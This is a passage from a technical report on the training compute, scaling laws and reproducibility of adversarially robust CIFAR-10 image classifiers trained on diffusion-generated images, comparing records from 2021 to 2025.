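Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, reached 74.97% (74.94% in their main results table) with a different kind of network, a vision transformer. It cuts an image into square patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. In every layer, a step called attention updates each patch with information from all the others, and the network then processes every patch with the same weights. A convolution combines only neighbouring positions.

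Their network, ViT-L/2, is the "large" size, with 302 million parameters. The 2 is the width of a patch in pixels, so a CIFAR-10 image becomes 256 patches. Transformers easily overfit small datasets, and the best earlier one on RobustBench scored only 57.58%. Wu and colleagues made up for the lack of data by reusing the 50 million generated images that Wang and colleagues had published, so they spent no compute on generating images.

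Training lasted 10,000 epochs with batches of 1,024, on a Google machine called a TPU v4-256 that completed 3.18 steps a second:

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 50{,}000}{1{,}024 \times 3.18} \approx 153{,}500 \text{ seconds} \approx 43 \text{ hours}$$

Google numbers its v4 machines by cores, and each chip has two cores, so a v4-256 has 128 chips. The run therefore took about 5,500 chip-hours.

The FLOP rule for Wide ResNets does not apply to Wu and colleagues' transformer, which uses each weight once per patch, or 256 times per image, compared with an average of about 146 times in a Wide ResNet. At two operations per use and 27 forward passes per training image, that comes to about 13,800 FLOPs per parameter per image, or 2.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs for the run. Attention adds about 4%. Wu and colleagues point out that their network has fewer parameters than the WRN-94-16, but it needs about 46% more FLOPs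 per image.

By this count, each chip averaged 106 teraflops, or 39% of its rated peak of 275. The run did ten times as much arithmetic as Wang and colleagues' run in only twice as many chip-hours. The chips differ, but they are similar enough for the comparison to show that FLOPs alone can greatly exaggerate the growth in cost.

Wu and colleagues also tried smaller models and shorter training runs. The chip-hours here come from their published speeds, such as 10.34 steps a second for the smaller ViT-B/2.

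| Network | Parameters | Epochs | Chip-hours | Training FLOPs | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 2,000 | 340 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 71.31% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 6,000 | 1,010 | 3.5 × 10²⁰ | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 2,000 | 1,090 | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 72.17% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 10,000 | 5,460 | 2.1 × 10²¹ | 74.97% |

The run that used the least compute took 2.6 hours and beat the score of Peng and colleagues with little more than half the arithmetic. Besides changing the architecture, Wu and colleagues used a newer optimiser, Lion, and lowered the TRADES weight β from 5 to 3. Lion barely helps a Wide ResNet, though. A WRN-28-10 scored 67.42% with it and 67.31% with the original recipe. The transformer did need Lion, because ViT-B/2 classified only 75.06% of clean images correctly with the older optimiser.

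### The six runs side by side

| Run | Model | Images generated | Images seen | Batch | Hardware | Training time | Training FLOPs | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021 | WRN-70-16 | 1 million | 40 million | 1,024 | Not stated | Not stated | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | 64.25% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | WRN-70-16 | 100 million | 100 million | 1,024 | 32 TPU v3 cores | 30 hours (doubtful) | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 66.11% |
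| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 100 million | 1,024 | 8 A100s | 331 hours | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 70.69% |
| Peng and colleagues, 2023 | Ra WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 100 million | 1,024 | Not stated | Not stated | 2.1 × 10²⁰ or more | 71.07% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | WRN-94-16 | 300 million | 500 million | 2,048 | Not stated | Not stated | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | ViT-L/2 | 50 million, reused | 500 million | 1,024 | 128 TPU v4 chips | 43 hours | 2.1 × 10²¹ | 74.97% |

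The training times are the published speeds multiplied by the length of each run.

The 74.97% appears to be the highest published robust accuracy for this threat model that no stronger attack has since lowered. As of April 2026, RobustBench did not list the model and still ranked the WRN-94-16 first. It also listed a higher AutoAttack score, 75.28%, for MeanSparse, a 2024 method that adds an operation to an already trained network, in this case the WRN-94-16. That score was 1.57 points above the original network's and required no further training run, but a stronger attack, which uses an approximate gradient where the added operation obscures the true one, cut it to 73.10%, below the original network's score.

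*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) also uses the diffusion model's internal representations of images as an extra training signal. This consistently improved robustness on CIFAR-10 and two other datasets, and it complemented the generated images. It also adds compute that the FLOP rule leaves out, because the diffusion model has to process training images as well as produce them.

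### What each added point cost

Beating a record requires a whole new training run, so a simple way to compare records is to divide each run's full training compute by the points it added to the previous best. The A100-hours below assume the speed that Wang and colleagues measured.

| Run | Points added | Training FLOPs per point | A100-hours per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi and colleagues | 7.05 | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 150 |
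| Gowal and colleagues | 1.86 | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 1,400 |
| Wang and colleagues | 4.58 | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ | 580 |
| Peng and colleagues | 0.38 | 5.5 × 10²⁰ | 7,000 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 2.64 | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 6,900 |
| Wu and colleagues | 1.26 | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 21,000 |

The compute needed for each added point rose about 140-fold from the lowest figure to the highest, but it fell in 2023, when better generated images became available. Including image generation would make that fall much steeper, since sampling from DDPM adds up to 8,000 V100-hours per point to the figure for Gowal and colleagues. The last row overstates the chip-hours actually used, which were about 4,300 per added point on the hardware that Wu and colleagues had.

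This measure depends heavily on the size of the gain. If the true advantage of Peng and colleagues' network were 0.8 points instead of 0.38, its compute per point gained would roughly halve. The measure also mixes the effect of more compute with the effect of better ideas.

A cleaner comparison is between runs that use the same network and images and differ only in training length. Wang and colleagues raised a WRN-28-10 from 63.84% to 67.30% by adding 2,000 epochs, which took 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, or about 130 A100-hours, per point. Longer training raised ViT-B/2 from 71.31% to 72.52% at 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs per point, and ViT-L/2 from 72.17% to 74.97% at 6 × 10²⁰. These figures come from different networks, so they do not lie on one curve, but each point took over 70 times as much arithmetic for ViT-L/2 as for the WRN-28-10. Chip-hours per point rose only about twelvefold, again because the TPU program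 ran so much faster.

### The search behind a record

The final run often uses less than half of a project's compute. Bartoldson and colleagues report 238 training runs and a total of more than 10²² FLOPs, including the record run. That total is at least seven times the compute of the record run alone. At Wang and colleagues' training speed, it would take more than 125,000 A100-hours. That would cost about $250,000 at $2 an hour, and eight A100s would need 1.8 years to do it.

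Most of this went into a grid of experiments that measured how robustness depends on the size of the network and on the number and quality of the images. The grid covered eight Wide ResNets, from 6 million to 316 million parameters. Bartoldson and colleagues trained each on five amounts of data from four sets of 100 million generated images, and on three amounts from three sets of 30 million. That makes 29 runs per network and 232 in total. Adding up their sizes gives

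$$7822 \times (9.71 \times 10^{8}) \times (9.95 \times 10^{8}) \approx 7.6 \times 10^{21} \text{ FLOPs}$$

where the first bracket is the eight parameter counts added together and the second is the images seen in one network's 29 runs. The grid alone therefore took more than five times the compute of the record run. The record run and the other large models trained at the end account for most of the rest. There were also preliminary runs to choose batch sizes and learning rates, and the published total may not include them.

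The seven image sets held 490 million images. Generating them at EDM's speed would take about 3,100 A100-hours, roughly as many as Wang and colleagues used for their whole record run, including both image generation and training.

Not all of this compute should be counted toward a single record. The grid was a study in its own right, and its results also guided several models that needed less compute, one of which reached 71.59% with about as much training compute as Wang and colleagues used. But the researchers also used the grid's results to choose the size of their large networks, and without those results, another group might have used a similar amount of compute on a worse combination.

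Smaller searches have also led to records. Wang and colleagues' experiments on the WRN-28-10 took about three times as many A100-hours as their final training run. Wu and colleagues did most of their tuning on ViT-B/2. They compared label smoothing (softening the target labels), values of β, optimisers and shares of generated images in about 20 runs of 1,000 or 2,000 epochs. At their published speed, these runs took about 5,000 chip-hours, slightly less than the record run itself. They said they used the smaller network and only 1,000 epochs in the last of these comparisons because their computing resources were limited.

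The two records of 2021 each took twice the training compute shown in the table, not counting any search for the settings. Rebuffi and colleagues trained two models for every setting and kept the one that did better on held-out images, and Gowal and colleagues followed the same protocol.

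## How much of that compute was needed?

Wang and colleagues could have reached the same robust accuracy with about 20% less training compute by training a smaller network on more images. Most other ways of saving compute would have lowered the accuracy, though some by very little. The 20% figure comes from scaling laws that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to their grid of experiments. These are formulas that predict a network's loss from its size and its training data.

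### A formula for the loss

The eight Wide ResNets in the grid trained on images from seven generator settings, with FIDs from 35.5 (EDM with 5 steps) down to 1.65 (discriminator guidance with 20 steps). With few exceptions, a network trained on each image only once, and it used no real photographs, so the results show how much each additional generated image lowers the loss. This is the TRADES loss on the CIFAR-10 test images under a 40-step PGD attack.

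Bartoldson and colleagues fitted three kinds of scaling law. The easiest to work with can be written as

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E', \qquad B' = B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}, \qquad E' = E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\epsilon}$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of images seen. The first term is the loss due to the network's limited size, and the second is the loss due to limited data. E′ is a floor that would remain even with an infinitely large network and endless images of the same quality. The fitted constants are:

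| A | B | E | α | β | ε | ζ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.69 | 9.89 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.16 | −0.28 |

Worse images raise the floor because ε is positive. They also shrink the data term because ζ is negative, so generating more of them helps less.

The researchers first fitted the five main constants to 40 runs on the best images, then fitted ε and ζ to runs on three EDM sets. The formula also predicted the losses on two sets left out of the fit. It worked poorly when they included the worst images (FID 35.5), which is one reason they also tried a more complex form.

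Training compute C is about 7822ND, so at a fixed budget a larger network means fewer images. The loss is lowest where shifting a little compute from one to the other no longer changes it. That happens when αA/N^α equals βB′/D^β, which gives the compute-optimal split:

$$N^* = G\left(\frac{C}{7822}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad D^* = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{7822}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B'}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

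The two exponents are 0.49 and 0.51, so when the compute budget doubles, the network and the number of images should each grow by a factor of about 1.4.

That balance holds only for good images. In a separate fit to the learning curves, the exponent for network size was 0.56 with images from PFGM++ (FID 1.76) but 0.73 with the worst images. A group with a poor generator should therefore put more of its extra compute into a larger network.

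### The same budget, split differently

For the record run of Wang and colleagues, C/7822 is 267 million parameters times 100 million images, or 2.67 × 10¹⁶. At an FID of 1.65, B′ is 7.53 and G is 0.85, so

$$N^* \approx 0.85 \times (2.67 \times 10^{16})^{0.4894} \approx 9.3 \times 10^{7}, \qquad D^* \approx 2.9 \times 10^{8}$$

The best split under the formula is therefore a network about a third as large, trained on nearly three times as many images. The table compares this split with others that need the same compute. The last column gives accuracy, estimated from loss using a straight line that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to their own runs. The estimates are for networks trained without real photographs and tested with the 40-step PGD attack, which gives scores about a point higher than AutoAttack.

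| Parameters | Images seen | Loss from network size | Loss from limited data | Total loss | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79 million | 338 million | 0.085 | 0.082 | 0.728 | 71.2% |
| 93 million (optimum) | 287 million | 0.082 | 0.085 | 0.728 | 71.2% |
| 178 million | 150 million | 0.070 | 0.099 | 0.730 | 71.0% |
| 267 million (as trained) | 100 million | 0.064 | 0.109 | 0.733 | 70.8% |
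| 366 million | 73 million | 0.059 | 0.117 | 0.737 | 70.5% |

The optimum is very flat. Nearly doubling the network from 93 to 178 million parameters loses less than 0.2 points, and even the split that Wang and colleagues used loses only 0.4. This flatness helps because the best size is uncertain. The published constants are rounded to two decimals, and the rounding of α alone could move the best size anywhere between about 80 and 108 million parameters.

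The recommendation also lies outside the grid, which had no network between 53 and 122 million parameters and none trained on more than 100 million images. The researchers also excluded from the fit any network below 100 million parameters trained on more than 10 million good images, because the smallest networks did worse in such runs than the formula predicted. Including those runs changes the recommended size only slightly, to 88 million parameters.

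Bartoldson and colleagues tested the recommendation directly by training a WRN-82-8, with 79 million parameters, at about the budget of the earlier record. It reached 71.59%, which is 0.90 points above the WRN-70-16 of Wang and colleagues. RobustBench also ranks it above the modified WRN-70-16 of Peng and colleagues. Because the network is much smaller, it needs about 70% less compute to classify an image.

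The formula predicts that the better split accounts for only 0.4 of the 0.90 points. The WRN-82-8 was also trained on better images, from three generators with FIDs of 1.65 to 1.82, whereas the earlier run used only the generator with an FID of 1.82. The formula predicts a gain of up to 0.3 points from that difference. The new network was also deeper and had six times as many distinct images. Retraining a WRN-70-16 on the new images would have separated these effects.

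The saving in compute fits the formula better. By the formula, an optimal run would need 23% less compute to reach the loss predicted for the original split. Bartoldson and colleagues matched the old record with 20% fewer FLOPs. Among the networks and image counts they list, the only pairing that uses that amount of compute is a WRN-58-12, with 122 million parameters, trained on 175 million images.

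A 20% saving in FLOPs may not save any GPU time. In the runs of Wang and colleagues, each GPU performed about a quarter fewer FLOPs per second on the narrower WRN-28-10 than on the WRN-70-16. If a WRN-82-8 ran at the lower rate, the full budget would take about 3,400 A100-hours instead of 2,648. Timing these networks on the same hardware would show whether the saving is real, but nobody seems to have published such timings.

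### Trading network size for training time

A group that plans to use a classifier heavily may want one smaller than the compute-optimal size. It can make up for the smaller network with more training, up to a point. If the network is ω times the optimal size, the formula gives the factor by which the number of images must grow to keep the loss the same:

$$\omega_D = \left(1 - \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\,(\omega^{-\alpha} - 1)\right)^{-1/\beta}$$

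This is a simplified form of the published equation. At the optimum, the size term is β/α times the data term at every budget.

Halving the network from its optimal size requires about 2.3 times as many images and raises total compute by 14%. Bartoldson and colleagues put the increase at about 10%, and the difference may come from rounding. At a quarter of the optimal size, compute roughly doubles. Below about 5% of the optimal size, no number of images could make up for the missing capacity, because the expression in brackets becomes negative.

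In practice the limit probably comes sooner, because small networks trained for a long time did worse than the formula predicts. The runs of Wang and colleagues show the same pattern. The formula predicts a gain of about 0.75 points from training their WRN-28-10 for 2,400 epochs instead of 1,600, but the extra training added only 0.20.

### What shorter training and fewer images cost

That result comes from a series of runs in which Wang and colleagues varied only the length of training. All used a WRN-28-10, 20 million generated images and a batch size of 2,048. The A100-hours follow from the reported time per epoch.

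| Epochs | A100-hours | Final robust accuracy | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 92 | 63.84% | |
| 800 | 184 | 65.63% | 1.79 |
| 1,200 | 276 | 66.60% | 0.97 |
| 1,600 | 368 | 67.10% | 0.50 |
| 2,000 | 460 | 67.17% | 0.07 |
| 2,400 | 552 | 67.30% | 0.13 |

Training for 1,600 epochs instead of the longest run's 2,400 saves 184 A100-hours and loses only 0.2 points, which is close to the variation between repeated runs. Training for 400 epochs saves five-sixths of the compute but loses 3.5 points. These are separate runs, each with its own learning-rate schedule, so stopping a long run early would probably give a worse result than the table shows.

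The number of generated images matters less in short runs. The next table covers 400-epoch runs with batches of 512, and its last column gives the time to generate the images with EDM at 20 steps.

| Generated images | Robust accuracy at best epoch | A100-hours to generate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million, selected from 5 million | 63.35% | 44 |
| 5 million | 64.05% | 44 |
| 10 million | 64.19% | 87 |
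| 20 million | 64.27% | 175 |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 437 |

Using 1 million generated images instead of 50 million lowers accuracy by 1.2 points. The 1 million were selected from a set of 5 million, and keeping the whole set would have raised accuracy by 0.7 points with no more compute. Without the selection step, generating 1 million images would take about 9 A100-hours, though the accuracy might differ.

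For a short run, 5 million images look like the sensible choice. Generating 50 million would take nearly five times as long as training the WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs, and would gain half a point.

The number of generated images matters more in longer runs. With 800 epochs and batches of 1,024, the model with 1 million images reached 63.96% and the one with 5 million reached 65.40%, so the gap had doubled to 1.4 points. At 1,600 epochs, 5 million images gave 66.34% and 20 million gave 67.14%. Such gaps are expected because a network that trains longer on a small set sees the same images more often.

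The third way to save compute is to use fewer sampling steps. Wang and colleagues tested this with 1 million images and 400 epochs. The generation times here are scaled up to the 50 million images of the record run.

| Sampling steps | FID | Robust accuracy | A100-hours for 50 million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.54 | 57.78% | 104 |
| 10 | 2.48 | 62.81% | 215 |
| 15 | 1.85 | 63.24% | 325 |
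| 20 | 1.82 | 63.35% | 437 |
| 40 | 1.88 | 63.03% | 881 |

Fifteen steps would have saved about 110 A100-hours, with a drop in performance too small to distinguish from noise. Ten steps halve the generation time, saving 222 A100-hours, but lose half a point. That is a bad trade for a record run, because by the scaling law the WRN-70-16 would need about 35% more training images to regain the half point, which would take roughly 900 A100-hours. The loss might also be larger in a long run. By the formula, the worse images would lower performance by about a full point at 100 million images seen, because the higher floor matters more as the other terms shrink.

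### How far more compute could go

According to the formula, a tenfold increase in compute removes about 24% of the loss above the floor. For an optimal run at Wang and colleagues' compute budget, the first tenfold increase would add about 3 points of accuracy, and the next would add 2.3. The WRN-94-16, which falls within this range, beat the WRN-70-16 by 3.0 points, close to the 2.9 that the formula predicts.

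At much larger compute budgets, the floor E′ is the main limit on accuracy. With images of FID 1.65, E′ is 0.56, which limits accuracy to about 84% however much compute is used. With perfect images (FID 0), the floor falls to 0.48 and the limit rises to about 90%, close to the human accuracy that Bartoldson and colleagues estimated. They calculate that reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ FLOPs even with unlimited perfect data, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 GPUs. This is about five billion times the training compute of Wang and colleagues. The most compute-efficient way to use that budget would be to train a network with around 3 trillion parameters on 45 trillion thumbnail images.

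The estimate of 10³⁰ shows that scaling the present recipe is not a feasible way to reach 90%, but the exponent is unreliable because small changes in the target greatly change the compute required close to the floor. Lowering the target accuracy by one point would reduce the required compute about 300-fold.

The three kinds of scaling law also diverge when extrapolated. For PFGM++ images and 10²⁵ FLOPs, they predict losses of 0.50, 0.61 and 0.63, which convert to accuracies of roughly 88%, 80% and 79%. The law with the lowest predicted loss follows the best loss seen at each level of compute and sets no lower limit on loss. Bartoldson and colleagues describe the results of the three methods as similar. That is fair for choosing network size at today's budgets, but a gap of nearly ten points in predicted accuracy is large for a forecast. Bartoldson (2024) released code that can derive the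 scaling laws, so others can try different forms.

Converting loss to accuracy adds another uncertainty. A straight line fits the observed runs very well (R² = 0.98), but it would give an accuracy of 126% at zero loss, so the relationship must bend somewhere. The limit of 90% assumes that it stays straight far beyond the data.

### Attacked images that no longer show their label

A limit below 100% would make sense if some attacks changed what the picture shows. To check this, Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team and GPT-4 classify the 2,629 attacked test images that their WRN-94-16 got wrong.

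The people classified about 64% of these difficult images correctly on average. Assuming they would also have recognised all 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%. GPT-4 classified 44% of the difficult images correctly, which gives 85.31% under the same assumption.

The researchers called an image invalid unless at least two of the four raters, or one person with high confidence, gave the original label. They found 727 invalid images. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, so an altered horse, for example, really did look like a dog. The rest were mostly too unclear to recognise. Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the human estimate rises to 96.46%.

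This is good evidence that a change of 8/255 can sometimes alter a picture's apparent class, contrary to the usual assumption behind the threat model. It is weaker evidence for a ceiling at exactly 90%. The raters scored about 25 points higher, or near 89%, on the unaltered versions of the same images. They got around 300 of the images wrong before any attack, which accounts for about 3 of the 9.5 points missing from the human score. Three raters from one team are also a small sample, and an attack on a different network would have produced different images. The close agreement between the human score and the scaling law's limit may be partly luck.

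Invalid images may also waste training compute. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that the ordinary ten-step training attack turned into something between a horse and a dog, but that the network would still be trained to label "horse". They suggest removing such images during training, but their results do not show how common these images are or how much accuracy removing them would add.

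### Does the formula hold for other images and networks?

All of the scaling experiments used CIFAR-10 and Wide ResNets, with FID as the only measure of image quality. FID does not measure how reliable the images' labels are. In Wang and colleagues' tests, class-conditional images made in 10 steps had a worse FID than unconditional images made in 20 (2.48 against 1.96), yet they gave a more robust classifier (62.81% against 62.45%). The likely reason is that an image generated for a particular class has a more reliable label than one labelled afterwards by another network.

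*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* tentatively suggests that image quality may not be the main reason generated images help. Training with them led a WRN-28-10 to concentrate the information it needed for classification in 11 dimensions instead of 14, perhaps because generated images are easier to classify than real ones. If the suggestion is right, the limit for "perfect" images at FID 0 may not describe the best possible training data.

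The vision transformers of Wu and colleagues allow a rough test on another kind of network. The last column of the table gives the estimated score of a compute-optimal Wide ResNet trained with the same FLOPs, calculated from the WRN-82-8's measured 71.59% using the scaling law. The first row is a shorter run from *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, with 20 million generated images instead of 50 million.

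| Transformer | Epochs | Training FLOPs | Robust accuracy | Estimate for a Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 500 | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ | 66.41% | 68.3% |
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 71.31% | 70.7% |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁰ | 72.52% | 72.3% |
| ViT-L/2 | 2,000 | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 72.17% | 72.6% |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 2.1 × 10²¹ | 74.97% | 74.6% |

From 10²⁰ FLOPs upward, the transformers stay within about 0.6 points of the estimate for a Wide ResNet. They were trained with images from EDM alone, and might have scored higher with the better mix of images. At the smallest budget, the transformer scores below both the estimate and an actual Wide ResNet, a WRN-28-10 that reached 67.17% after 2,000 epochs with about the same compute.

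The new architecture therefore did not greatly reduce the FLOPs needed for high robustness, although it ran far more efficiently on its hardware. ViT-B/2, trained on 300 million images, beat a ViT-L/2 trained on 100 million and used about 17% less compute, which supports the advice to train smaller networks for longer. ViT-B/2's 85 million parameters and 300 million images are close to the split the formula gives for a Wide ResNet trained with somewhat less compute. Five runs are too few to fit a separate scaling law for transformers, so their best split and any ceiling on their accuracy remain unknown.

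## Can an outside group reproduce the results?

An outside group can check most of the record scores and, given the hardware, retrain some of the record models. It is less certain that a new full-length run would reach the same score, because none of the groups discussed here reports repeating another group's record run at full scale. The existing replications use smaller networks or fewer images. Two came within about 0.2 points of the original score, and one missed it by 1.7 points.

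### Re-testing, retraining and rebuilding

Running AutoAttack again on a trained model is the form of reproduction that requires the least compute. It needs the weights, the code that defines the network, the CIFAR-10 test images and, for a WRN-70-16, a few dozen A100-hours. A re-test can catch a faulty evaluation, but it can't show whether a second training run would do as well.

A rough check can take even less compute. Gowal and colleagues published the score of their record model after each of AutoAttack's four stages. It was 68.46% after the first attack, 66.13% after the second and 66.11% after the third. The fourth, Square Attack, broke no further images. Someone who only wants to confirm that a downloaded model works could stop after two attacks and save the roughly 35 A100-hours that Square Attack takes. Stopping early would be unwise for a new kind of defence, because Square Attack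 is the only one of the four that works without gradients.

Retraining on the original generated images tests the training recipe. It requires the images, the training code and the full list of settings, and it takes as much GPU time as the original training. If the new score matches the old one, the old score did not depend on a lucky run or on a detail the paper left out.

A full reproduction also requires generating the images again. For the record of Wang and colleagues this is fairly simple, because the EDM generator is public and takes the class label as an input. The new images would differ individually from the originals but come from the same distribution. EDM's sampler adds no noise after the start, so the starting noise and the label determine each image. In principle, a published list of random seeds should therefore be enough to regenerate the set almost exactly.

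Rebuilding the images of Gowal and colleagues would be harder because a separate classifier, with 95.68% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, labeled them. A group using a different classifier would get somewhat different labels, with different mistakes.

### What each group released

| Record | Trained weights | Training code | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi and colleagues, 64.25% | Public | Public (JAX) | 1 million, all public |
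| Gowal and colleagues, 66.11% | Public | Public (JAX) | 1 million public, of 100 million used |
| Wang and colleagues, 70.69% | Tested by other groups | Public (PyTorch) | 50 million, public |
| Peng and colleagues, 71.07% | Tested by RobustBench | Public | 50 million, apparently the same set |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 73.71% | Tested and modified by other groups | Public (PyTorch) | 300 million, no release announced |
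| Wu and colleagues, 74.97% | No link in the paper | No link in the paper | Reused the public 50 million |

DeepMind released the weights for both 2021 records in two formats, one for JAX (Google's library for numerical computing) and one for PyTorch. The same models are in RobustBench's own collection, so a user can load them easily. The release labels one of the models trained on 100 million images a "WRN-70-16" with 63.44% robust accuracy, but the paper reports that score for the WRN-28-10.

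That release includes 1 million DDPM images each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. This is enough to retrain the 64.25% model, but retraining the 66.11% model requires generating 100 million images first, which by the estimates above could take several times as much GPU time as the training. The code of Rebuffi and colleagues is in a DeepMind repository with an Apache 2.0 licence, which allows reuse and modification. It is unclear whether the licence also covers the images.

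Wang and colleagues made the most useful release for later work. Their images are public, and at least two other groups have trained on them. P2333 posted a page called *DM-Improves-AT* on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. The page has the same name as Wang and colleagues' code repository and lists the Apache 2.0 licence. Downloading the full set takes less than four hours at 100 megabits per second, while generating it again takes 437 A100-hours.

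There is also good indirect evidence that other groups obtained Wang and colleagues' weights. Peng and colleagues list a WRN-70-16 with the same published figures, 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy, and add a score under 20-step PGD that is not in the earlier paper. A new training run would be very unlikely to match both figures to the hundredth of a point, so Peng and colleagues probably tested the original model.

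Wu and colleagues wrote that the 300 million images behind the 73.71% record were not public when they submitted their own paper, so they could not train on them. The paper by Bartoldson and colleagues links to code but does not announce a release of the images, and neither does the official software record, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Adversarial Robustness Limits* (2024), which puts the code under the permissive MIT licence. The images would fill about 920 gigabytes uncompressed, which may be part of the reason. Without them, an outside group has to generate 100 million images with each of three different generators. The model's weights did reach others, since the MeanSparse developers added their operation to the trained WRN-94-16.

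The highest score, 74.97%, is the hardest to check. The paper by Wu and colleagues links to neither code nor weights. The images are public and the paper gives most of the settings, so a group with enough hardware could attempt a new run, though Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the computing power needed may limit reproduction by researchers with fewer resources. But nobody outside the team can attack the original model unless the researchers share it. Earlier record-setting models held up under years of such attacks, which this model has not yet faced.

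### The withdrawn photographs

Some older records have public weights but missing training data. In 2020 DeepMind trained a WRN-70-16 to 65.88% with extra photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images. Anyone can still download and test that model, but outsiders can no longer retrain it exactly. After the maintainers withdrew the collection, DeepMind said it would not share the images it had selected until it had checked each one by hand, and it pointed people to the generated images instead. The 66.58% model from 2021 has the same problem.

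Another group had earlier published its own selection of photographs with machine-made labels, which can serve as a substitute but does not give quite the same result. Rahul Rade rewrote DeepMind's training code and posted it as *Adversarial Robustness* under the name imrahulr. He tells users to expect scores about 0.5 points below DeepMind's published ones when they train with the substitute photographs. That difference is larger than the gap between some records. Generated images avoid this problem as long as the generator stays public, because a group can generate an equivalent set if the original is lost.

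### Four generations of code

Most of these records trace back to one training pipeline, which DeepMind published in JAX and never released in PyTorch. Rade wrote an unofficial PyTorch version in 2021, Wang and colleagues built their program on it, and Bartoldson and colleagues extended Wang's program.

Sharing code helped the field move quickly, and it makes comparisons between neighbouring records cleaner. But agreement between records is weaker evidence than it looks, because a mistake in the shared code could affect several of them at once. The only inherited quirk anyone has tested so far, drawing images with replacement, seems harmless. Bartoldson and colleagues ran their scaling experiments on a cluster that stopped every job after 12 hours, and each restart reshuffled the images, which caused some repeats. They found no notable difference between runs with and without this effect.

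The training recipe also changed. Gowal and colleagues ran the ten-step training attack with Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes, while Wang and colleagues used plain sign steps. In the DeepMind work, CutMix had added 0.63 points to the first record model, but when Wang and colleagues tried it on a WRN-28-10 with 1 million EDM images, robust accuracy fell from 63.35% to 62.81%. Four other augmentation methods did not help either. Wang and colleagues suggest that the benefit depends on the implementation, though the network and images also differed.

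Old software is another obstacle. Rade tested his code with PyTorch 1.8.0 and Python 3.8.5, and DeepMind's release also specifies particular library versions. A group with newer GPUs will probably have to update the code before it runs, and then check that the update has not changed the results.

### The replications so far

Three groups have trained models close enough to those of Wang and colleagues for a comparison. All scores are for CIFAR-10.

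| Group | Model and data | Original score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nieth and colleagues | WRN-28-10, 1 million images | 63.35% | 63.13% |
| Nieth and colleagues, l2 limit | WRN-28-10, 1 million images | 79.98% | 80.79% |
| Wu and colleagues | WRN-28-10, 2,400 epochs | 67.31% | 67.42% |
| Peng and colleagues | WRN-28-10, 1 million images | 63.35% | 61.66% |
| Peng and colleagues | WRN-70-16, 1 million images | 65.54% | 65.02% |

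In *Large-Scale Dataset Pruning in Adversarial Training through Data Importance Extrapolation*, Nieth, Altstidl and colleagues (2024) studied which generated images are worth keeping. As a baseline, they trained on 1 million images drawn at random from the 5 million that Wang and colleagues had released, using the same network and training procedure. Their result was 0.22 points below the original.

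That is close, even though the two sets of images were different. Wang and colleagues selected theirs with a classifier, while Nieth and colleagues did no selection. The selection step therefore seems to add little under the usual threat model. Under the l2 limit, which restricts the overall size of the change instead of the change to each pixel, training on the unselected images did better by 0.81 points. One run of each kind isn't enough to show whether selection does harm there, but it doesn't look necessary.

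The rerun by Wu and colleagues is the most independent of the three. They trained in JAX on TPUs, without the PyTorch code that the Livermore group inherited, so the result held up on different hardware and software. They followed the earlier recipe but switched to the Lion optimiser. Lion was unstable at first, so they halved the learning rate and doubled the weight decay. The rerun is not an exact replication, because a gain from Lion could have hidden a loss from something else. They chose the smaller network because they lacked the compute for a WRN-70-16, and they considered its results representative.

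Peng and colleagues got less encouraging results, with their WRN-28-10 falling 1.69 points short. A likely cause is the activation function, the nonlinear operation after each convolution. Wang and colleagues used SiLU, a smooth function, while Peng and colleagues default to the older ReLU. In Peng and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, replacing ReLU with SiLU raised a ResNet-50's accuracy under PGD by 3.48 points. If their CIFAR-10 baselines used ReLU, the shortfall is not a failure of the original recipe. But the paper does not say whether they did, and omissions like this make replication difficult.

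The closest thing to a full-scale rerun is one of the grid runs in the scaling study by Bartoldson and colleagues. It trained a WRN-70-16 on 100 million images from EDM at 20 steps, matching the record run of Wang and colleagues in network, generator and number of images seen. Unlike the record run, it used no real photographs, and its batch size was 2,048 instead of 1,024. Bartoldson and colleagues plotted losses and PGD accuracies for the grid but gave no AutoAttack score for this run, so it can't directly confirm the 70.69%.

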